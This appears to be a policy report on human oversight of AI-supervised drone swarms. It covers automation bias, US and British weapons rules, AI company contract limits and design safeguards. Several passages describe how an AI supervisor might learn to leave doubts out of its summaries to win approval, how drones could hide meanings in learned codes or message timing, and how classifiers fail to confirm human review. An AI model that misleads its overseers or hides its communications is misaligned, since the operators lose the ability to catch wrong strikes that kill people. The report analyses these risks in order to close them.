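The operator can transmit to the swarm only once a minute, a limit meant to make enemy interference harder. If the operator sees at some random moment that the swarm should stop, the order waits 30 seconds on average and up to a minute. A drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 900 metres in a minute. An operator who understands exactly what the drones are about to do may still be unable to stop them in time.

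Choosing the target in advance makes this arrangement safer than sending the drones to find their own. But if soldiers at the target surrender just after the operator's last transmission, the drones may attack before the next one. More frequent contact would give the operator more chances to intervene, but it would also make the signal easier for the enemy to detect or jam.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

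The Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents to a combination of human and machine failures. The automated tracking failed, as did the "identification friend or foe" system, which is meant to tell friendly aircraft from threats. Established practice also favoured the automated settings.

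The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. Both crew members died. Britain's Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that its inquiry had found that the Patriot's computer classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado's flight path matched the computer's criteria, and the battery received no friendly identification signal from it. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, rather than just those Iraq was likely to have.

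The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to the inquiry, they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had focused on general types of threat rather than on spotting false alarms. The battery was also missing some of its communications equipment, which gave the crew a poorer picture of the surrounding airspace.

The shootdown of the Navy F/A-18 came ten days later. It began with a false missile track and killed the pilot. In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and found that the system was largely automatic and that operators had been trained to trust the software. That approach might work during a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

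Those numbers make even a small error rate dangerous. If the software mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms during the campaign. An operator who had seen the software correctly identify thousands of aircraft would have little reason to doubt any one of those alarms.

The crew that shot down the Tornado could read the computer's classification, but they needed a way to find out that it was wrong, such as a second source of information, and time to use it. An operator who reads "launcher confirmed" on an AI supervisor's screen may have the same problem while handling reports from 40 vehicles instead of one radar.

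### What experiments have found about automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to test how readily people follow a machine's advice. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten pictures, with seven or ten seconds for each.

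In most rounds, participants then received advice, which could be right or wrong. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. Participants could then change their answers, and did 23 percent of the time.

Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with moderate familiarity with AI had a 29 percent chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI, compared with 19 percent for the least familiar and 22 percent for the most familiar. This suggests that a short introductory course on AI could make operators trust it too much, although the survey did not test such a course. People were also more likely to change their answers when the pictures were harder.

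These percentages cover both good and bad advice, so they measure how much the AI influenced people's answers rather than how often it caused errors. The participants were ordinary adults looking at pictures at home, with no lives at stake.

A later experiment gives some reason to expect better from soldiers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and better at judging when to trust the algorithm.

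Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, but they cannot prove it. Only 45 percent of the cadets contacted completed the survey, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest. The task also involved only one aircraft at a time, so it did not test whether a cadet would remain as careful after six hours of supervising 40 drones.

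People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice from a machine. Kahn and colleagues write that this happened on the USS Vincennes, where the Aegis combat system correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that finding. Telling operators to be more suspicious of machines would therefore prevent some wrong strikes but could cause others.

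Better software may not solve the problem either. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more errors from automation bias when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose an AI supervisor's summaries improve from one mistake in 100 to one in 1,000, but operators who used to catch 95 percent of the mistakes now catch only half. Operators would then miss a mistake in one of every 2,000 summaries, the same rate as before the software improved.

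### How supervising can make people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that operators become less able to supervise AI agents the more they rely on them. They stop practising the skills they would need to notice an error or take over. They also get used to approving requests that are nearly always harmless, and gradually stop paying attention to them. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem, in which reliable automation leaves people with only the rare, difficult cases and little practice at handling them.

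The danger increases if developers train the AI supervisor on those approvals. An operator with 30 seconds to decide is more likely to approve a short, confident summary than a long one full of doubts. If the training treats each approval as a success, the AI supervisor may learn to leave the doubts out, even if no one designed it to mislead the operator.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues for better design, and much of its evidence comes from people using AI to write software or text. Soldiers have some advantages over those users because they train together, work in shifts and know that mistakes can kill. But an operator in combat has less time than a programmer, who can usually leave a doubtful change until the next morning.

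Mitchell and colleagues suggest several remedies that armed forces could adopt. Operators could record their own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation, take regular breaks, and practise the task without AI. Supervisors could also insert known errors to test whether operators still notice them. Inserting a false target into a live mission would be reckless, because a drone might attack it, but it would be safe in a simulator. Simulator tests with 10, 20 and 40 drones would show how many planted errors an operator catches at each fleet size, which the OFFSET trials did not measure.

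One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while a plan is already under way. This reply is stronger for drones than for most office software, because drone operators may have to learn from wrong strikes which summaries to distrust.

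### Limits set before the mission

Operators don't have to supervise every decision if they can limit what the machines can do. Before launch, a commander could specify an area, a time limit, a list of permitted targets and a maximum number of attacks. The drones would then need permission for anything outside those limits. The commander can set the limits without the pressure of combat, and with help from lawyers and intelligence officers.

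In *War Elephants*, Feldman, Dant and Dreany (2024) add that trained operators could supervise weapons by watching for patterns in their behaviour, much as elephant handlers did in battle. An operator who sees ten drones drifting away from their search area can recall them without reading their messages. This is a plausible way to catch large failures, but an operator might not notice that a single drone is about to attack the wrong truck, because its behaviour might look normal. Feldman and colleagues support their proposal mainly with historical comparisons.

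Feldman and colleagues also warn that if a swarm loses communications or some of its drones, it could behave erratically and attack its own members or targets nobody had chosen. They recommend software that detects such a breakdown and disengages the weapons. This automatic stop would help most when the operator was out of contact, provided its designers had anticipated the signs of a breakdown.

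No list of limits can cover events that nobody expected. Suppose a commander permits attacks on military trucks inside a certain area for two hours. After one hour, the enemy starts using those trucks to move soldiers captured from the commander's side. The trucks, the place and the time still match the limits. A drone could hold back from attacking only if someone noticed the prisoners and got a message to it.

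Feldman and colleagues describe how Antigonus Gonatas besieged Megara in 266 BC with war elephants, which panicked and fled when the defenders covered pigs in tar, set them on fire and drove them at the elephants. Antigonus later had his elephants housed with pigs so that the elephants would get used to them. Armed forces can similarly add a limit after each surprise, but the first surprise may already have killed people.

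Tighter limits also create more work for the operator. If each of 40 vehicles asks for permission once every ten minutes, the operator receives four requests a minute. An operator who takes 20 seconds to answer each request can answer only three a minute. The queue grows by one request a minute, so after half an hour 30 requests are waiting. The commander could loosen the limits, use fewer vehicles or add a second operator.

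The effect of that queue depends on what the vehicles do while they wait. If they may attack unless the operator objects, an overloaded operator lets attacks through without checking them. If they must wait for approval, overload delays attacks, which is safer for civilians but may let the enemy escape or destroy the vehicles. The delay also gives the operator a strong reason to approve requests without reading them.

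## What oversight rules and design requirements say about machine-to-machine messages

Armed forces largely write their own rules on whether a drone must wait for an overloaded operator or may attack in the meantime. The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It does not require a person to approve every strike, and it does not mention messages between machines. Officials could still read some of its general requirements as applying to those messages.

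### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". A person can exercise judgement before launch by choosing an area, a time and a type of target. The directive sets conditions for autonomous weapon systems but does not prohibit them.

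The directive also requires the operator's screen to be readily understandable to trained operators and to give them "transparent feedback on system status". According to the directive, one way to make the screen understandable is to show clearly which actions the system will perform. Suppose drone 4 sends drone 7 an order to attack a truck. A screen that followed this advice would show that drone 7 was about to attack. It would not have to show that drone 4 had sent the order, or why, since "status" can mean only position, battery charge and current task.

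The directive's clause that comes closest to covering these messages calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". If a message from another drone counts as a data source, a learned code that nobody could explain would arguably break this rule. But the clause requires only what is "appropriate" given the harm a failure could cause, and the relevant personnel could be engineers at the factory. The directive also adopts a principle that military AI should be "traceable", which concerns the methods, data sources and documents behind a system. A manufacturer could fully document how it trained its drones without keeping any record of the messages they sent one another.

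Weapons must also pass realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, and testers must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". The second requirement is the directive's closest response to Klare's fear of tactics that nobody ordered. Later software changes must also be tested to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. Retraining a group of drones could give them a new code for their messages, because each training run tends to produce its own. The retraining would trigger new tests, but if the drones still flew correctly, testers would have to decide for themselves whether the new code mattered.

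The directive has no separate rule for weapons that lose contact with their operators. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the possible causes of failure. It also requires weapons to complete an attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or ask the operator. It does not specify which intentions apply if the commander has changed them since launch. The drones that had orders to destroy vehicles on a hill, and lost contact before friendly troops captured it, would still be within the original time and area, so those limits would not make them break off.

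The directive does not cover unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapon systems. It would therefore not cover an unarmed scout drone that misidentified a bus as a missile launcher, if officials considered the scout separately. They could instead treat the scout, the armed drones and the AI supervisor as one weapon system, much like the "functionally integrated" components in the Geneva draft. The requirements would then also cover the links between them.

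### Which groups of drones need senior approval

Three senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

Whether a group of drones needs this approval depends mainly on who chooses its targets. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. It distinguishes specific groups from classes of targets much as the chair of the Geneva talks did, so an attack on the four vehicles marked with Auterion's software would not need senior review, but Klare's order to destroy every radar would. Fury's attack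 in California would need review if the commander approved an attack on any truck that matched a description, but not if the commander approved an attack on one particular truck.

Such borderline cases are common enough that Tan (2026) sees a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* attributes this gap to the lack of any agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

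Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms, or uncrewed vehicles on operations, against objects such as incoming drones also do not need senior review. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding, so the Florida demonstration would not have needed the second approval, regardless of who picked the targets. That distinction would be harder to apply if weapons were tested on battlefields, as Hegseth has suggested, because the same flight could be both an experiment and a real attack.

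Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to support the reviewers, and that experts thought it made a vague process usable without adding major new limits on development. Outsiders know little about how reviewers apply the process. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had done so since, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons.

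The evidence on how well AI projects follow the Pentagon's broader guidelines is slightly better. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of the more than 300 military AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The office that helps teach staff about the guidelines had filled three of its 10 positions.

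Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But an armed force would rely on continuous monitoring to notice that drones had begun to use "search" in a new sense, and the language could drift for months if nobody was responsible for checking.

### Whether the directive has changed since 2023

The 2023 version of the directive appears to be still in force. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, called it the first major update since 2012, when he led the group that drafted the original. In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again and required a review every year after that. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, dates the memorandum to 5 June, which puts the deadline at 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

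The memorandum gives some idea of what the update may contain. It requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. An armed force could claim to meet this standard by watching where its drones flew and recalling them if they strayed. Monitoring "operation" might include monitoring the drones' messages, but the memorandum does not mention them.

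In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its targeting doctrine that envisions systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both could be accurate, since the doctrine concerns the future and the official described current practice. Directive 3000.09 would already permit the systems the doctrine envisions, subject to review.

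Congress has considered stricter rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a proposal that would require the Pentagon to build weapons that a human operator can supervise and stop, with fail-safes for manual control and adequate monitoring data. Weapons would also have to keep records of "target selection data and logic". This record-keeping requirement is more relevant to machine-to-machine messages than anything in the existing directive. If drone 4 passed a target to drone 7, a record of how drone 7 selected the target would be incomplete without the message, though even with the message the record could be a list of numbers that nobody understood.

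Other senators made overlapping proposals. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the defence bill to keep authority over lethal force with humans. Another bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would have operators keep a way to deactivate systems that behave in unintended or illegal ways.

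None of this is law. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's defence bill in July to protest the war with Iran. In November, Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that lawmakers were still negotiating the final version.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, since 8 September 2026, the Pentagon has required a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical software functions. Developers must also record which models and versions they used. These rules could apply to a translation program that an AI supervisor wrote for a new kind of drone. They would be much harder to apply to the orders the supervisor then sent during a mission, because those are messages rather than code that developers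 add to a product.

### The Orchestrator contest and lost contact

The Pentagon's guidance for its Orchestrator challenge deals with lost contact more directly than the directive does. According to Breaking Defense, the software must work when its connection comes and goes, and may eventually have to run on computers near the fighting, without access to the cloud. Its display must realistically show whether communications are available and what the machines are doing autonomously, to prevent "false assumptions of control".

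Suppose 12 of an operator's 40 drones have been out of contact for four minutes. A poorly designed display might still show them at their last known positions, with the same green symbols as the others. At 15 metres a second, each could by then be 3.6 kilometres away. The operator might press "stop" and believe that all 40 had stopped. A better display would grey out the 12 drones, show the time of their last report and state what their orders allow them to do without contact. It would mark the stop command as delivered only when each drone had confirmed it.

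Such a display could give an operator false confidence in another way. A green symbol would show that a drone could receive the operator's messages, but not that anyone understood the messages it received from other drones. The requirement to show autonomous behaviour realistically might cover this if evaluators interpreted it broadly, for example by requiring the screen to show when one drone had given another a new target.

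The guidance is also only a condition for entering a contest. It would have a lasting effect if the Pentagon copied it into the winners' contracts, but Directive 3000.09 does not require this.

### British policy and the legal review of new weapons

Britain's equivalent policy, Joint Service Publication 936, uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight". Related British doctrine describes the aim as meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for appropriate judgement and care, and clear human responsibility. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, compares the wording of Britain's policy with that of other armed forces.

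"Oversight" sounds more demanding than "judgement". A commander who approves a plan at nine o'clock for a drone attack at ten has exercised judgement, but oversight suggests that someone should still be watching at ten. However, "appropriate" qualifies both words, so British and American officers could reach the same decision about the same weapon. Neither phrase establishes whether the person watching must be able to follow the messages between the machines.

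Britain is also bound by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The article requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but Department of Defense policy requires legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

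Unreadable messages would not by themselves make a weapon illegal, but they would matter if they prevented reviewers from establishing that the weapon could distinguish soldiers from civilians. Article 36 does not specify how far reviewers may rely on test results instead of readable messages, and it does not require the state to publish their conclusions.

Reviewers would also have to decide whether to review each system separately or the combination as a whole. An armed force might already have legal reviews for a scout drone, an armed drone and a command program. If software then linked all three, a message from the scout could cause the armed drone to attack, a possibility not covered by the earlier reviews. Treating the combination as a new weapon would address this, but a mixed fleet could then require a new review every time a different model joined it.

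Armed forces are under pressure to shorten reviews. In October 2026 the Pentagon directed that legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should generally take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the necessary information, according to its announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*. That may be enough time for a radio jammer with a thorough manual, but interceptors that coordinated in a learned code would be harder to review because the manufacturer might be unable to describe the messages.

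### Limits in AI companies' contracts

AI companies can refuse to supply models for certain military uses, which could restrict AI supervisors before any government does. In late February 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic, which makes Claude, a supply chain risk because it would not give the military unrestricted access to its models. Hours later, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* examines the agreement's terms, which include a ban on using OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons systems.

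OpenAI said it would enforce the ban partly by keeping its models in cloud data centres and off "edge devices" such as the computer on a drone. The company reasoned that a weapon making its own decisions in battle needs a model on board, because an enemy can cut the weapon's connection to a data centre.

This reasoning fits the platform agent better than the AI supervisor. A supervisor like Fury's can run in a secure cloud and send tasks to smaller models on the vehicles. A cloud-only condition would keep OpenAI's models off the drones, but one of those models could still plan the attack from the cloud. Transformer reports that Anthropic made a similar objection, and quotes The Atlantic's description of the boundary between cloud and edge as "less a wall and more of a gradient".

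The ban on directing autonomous weapons, if it had enough force, would cover such a supervisor, but much depends on how "autonomous weapon" is defined. Directive 3000.09, to which OpenAI's agreement refers, classes drones that attack only targets an operator has selected as semi-autonomous. If OpenAI uses that definition, the ban might not apply to them. OpenAI also promised that a human would approve high-stakes decisions where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires it. This promise adds little to the directive, which does not require approval of every strike.

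OpenAI planned to use classifiers, programs that sort requests and can flag or block them, to check compliance. A person familiar with the negotiations told The Verge that a classifier could not confirm whether a human had reviewed a decision to attack. This objection is strong because a classifier in a data centre processes the text that goes into and out of the model, and "commander approved" would read the same whether the commander studied the plan or pressed a button without reading it.

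Anthropic did not oppose autonomous weapons on principle. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they might prove critical for national defence but that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous ones. Anthropic reportedly made a pitch for the Pentagon's $100 million swarm challenge, as did SpaceX.

The White House memorandum of June 2026 made such limits harder to maintain than they had been in early March. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which the armed forces depend, or prevent its use. OpenAI depends on that kind of control to enforce its conditions, since a company that hosts a model in its own cloud can block requests or withdraw the service.

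Crowell & Moring interprets the memorandum as ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is slightly narrower, applying to companies whose conduct has repeatedly been inconsistent with the policy, and agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. The memorandum does not name OpenAI or Anthropic, cancel OpenAI's terms or lift the designation of Anthropic. Outsiders have not seen OpenAI's full contract, so they cannot easily tell whether its terms have changed.

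None of the limits Transformer describes concerns whether people can read the messages a model sends to a drone. If a company withdrew from military work altogether, the armed forces could still use another supplier's model with the same problem.

### Design measures and what they cost

Engineers can make machine-to-machine messages easier to understand, or less dangerous when nobody understands them, whether or not a rule requires it. Each method makes the system slower, less flexible or more demanding of bandwidth.

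The simplest design requirement is a fixed vocabulary, which limits drones to messages from a list written by engineers. The Golden Horde bombs chose from a similar list of preset plays. Short codes take up less bandwidth than sentences, so the main drawback is lost flexibility. If the list contains "military truck" and "ambulance" but the drone sees a military truck with a red cross painted on it, it has to send whichever label fits better. Engineers could add "unclear, ask the operator", but the attack would then have to wait for an answer. Performance may also suffer, as it did at the medium junction in the experiments by Karten and colleagues.

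Engineers also have to fix under what conditions and at what times each message may be sent. Otherwise, drones could learn in training to give a documented code a new meaning, such as using priority 3 to report a lost target. They might also send information through timing, for example by transmitting on even seconds when they see a truck and on odd seconds when they don't. Sending every message at a fixed moment, say once a second, would prevent this. The average message would then wait half a second, which hardly matters for a search but could matter when two drones are about to collide.

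The AI supervisor can also read its plan back to the commander before carrying it out, as a pilot repeats an instruction to air traffic control. Repeating the commander's own words, such as "keep the bridge clear", would not reveal a misinterpretation, so a separate program should translate the instructions prepared for the vehicles back into English. The commander might then read "attack any vehicle on the bridge until 14:00, including buses" and correct the mistake.

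A read-back of 20 tasks, at 60 words each, would take the commander almost five minutes to read at 250 words a minute. When the plan changes, the program could show only the differences. That would be much quicker, but the commander would have to remember the rest. An armed force could require the read-back only for changes to the area, the types of target or the number of attacks, and let the drones alter their routes without approval.

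An independent log would preserve evidence that the AI supervisor's summary leaves out. A separate program would record each message when it was sent and again when it arrived, so that investigators could tell whether it had changed or disappeared on the way. The supervisor should not be able to edit the log.

Recording messages in English takes little storage or bandwidth. Forty drones together sending 480 messages a minute, each of about 120 bytes, produce roughly 3.5 megabytes an hour. Copying all of it to the operator would use less than 1 percent of a link that carries one million bits a second, although each extra transmission gives an enemy another chance to locate the sender. Latent messages take far more storage. If each were 524 million bits, the size of the full cache for a page of text, 480 messages a minute would fill about 31 gigabytes every minute. An armed force that used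 them inside a command-post computer might be tempted to keep only a sample.

Limits on area, time and targets work even if the messages are unreadable, as long as no message can change the limits. If engineers write the limits into the AI model's instructions, the model may misinterpret them, as it may any other sentence. A safer design puts them in a small, separate program between the platform agent and the weapon. This program would block the agent's request to fire if the drone was outside its area or its time had run out.

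Geographic limits also reduce flexibility. A drone could not attack a missile launcher 100 metres outside the permitted area until someone extended the limit. Limits also depend on accurate information. An enemy could send false satellite-navigation signals that made a drone miscalculate its position by 500 metres, which would in effect shift the permitted area by the same distance. Limits on targets are weaker than limits on time because the program has to rely on recognition software to tell a truck from a bus, whereas a time limit requires only a clock.

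The last measure is a stop command that bypasses the AI supervisor, so that the operator can end the mission even if the supervisor has misinterpreted it. The drone would have a separate receiver that could disarm the weapon directly, whatever the platform agent was doing. Department of Defense policy calls for clear procedures to deactivate a system's functions but does not require that they work independently of the AI supervisor.

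A stop command can fail if the enemy jams it. Engineers could instead let a drone attack only while it keeps receiving a signal that renews its permission. If the signal were sent every 10 seconds, a drone flying at 15 metres a second would travel at most 150 metres after the last signal before its permission lapsed. A 256-bit signal would use almost no bandwidth, but the operator's transmitter would have to send it 360 times an hour. The enemy could also end any attack by jamming the signal, as with orders that lapse after a period without contact.

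### Which kinds of unintelligible message remain uncovered

The requirements do not fully cover any of the five kinds of unintelligible message. The table matches each kind with the closest requirement in Directive 3000.09 or the Orchestrator guidance, and with the design measure that would help most. It leaves out the Senate's proposed rules, which are not law. It also leaves out Britain's wording on human oversight, Article 36 and the companies' contract limits, because they apply to a whole weapon or use rather than to particular kinds of message.

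| Kind of message | Closest existing requirement | Most useful design measure | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded but decodable | The directive's rule that trained operators must understand the interface | A fixed vocabulary with one code table for every vehicle | No duty to show operators the decoded messages |
| Too fast or too numerous | The directive's rule on status feedback, and the contest's rule against false assumptions of control | Limits on area, time and targets | No maximum number of messages or vehicles per operator |
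| Language drift or a learned code | The directive's rules on auditable data sources and on testing after software changes | A fixed vocabulary, with fixed rules for when to send each message | No duty to check whether meanings have changed |
| Latent messages | The directive's rule on auditable and explainable data sources | Limits that no message can change, and an independent stop command | No duty to translate latent messages or to avoid them in attacks |
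| Hidden meanings in readable text | The directive's rule on testing for emergent behaviour | Fixed wording and timing, with a log to compare orders and actions | No duty to look for hidden meanings |
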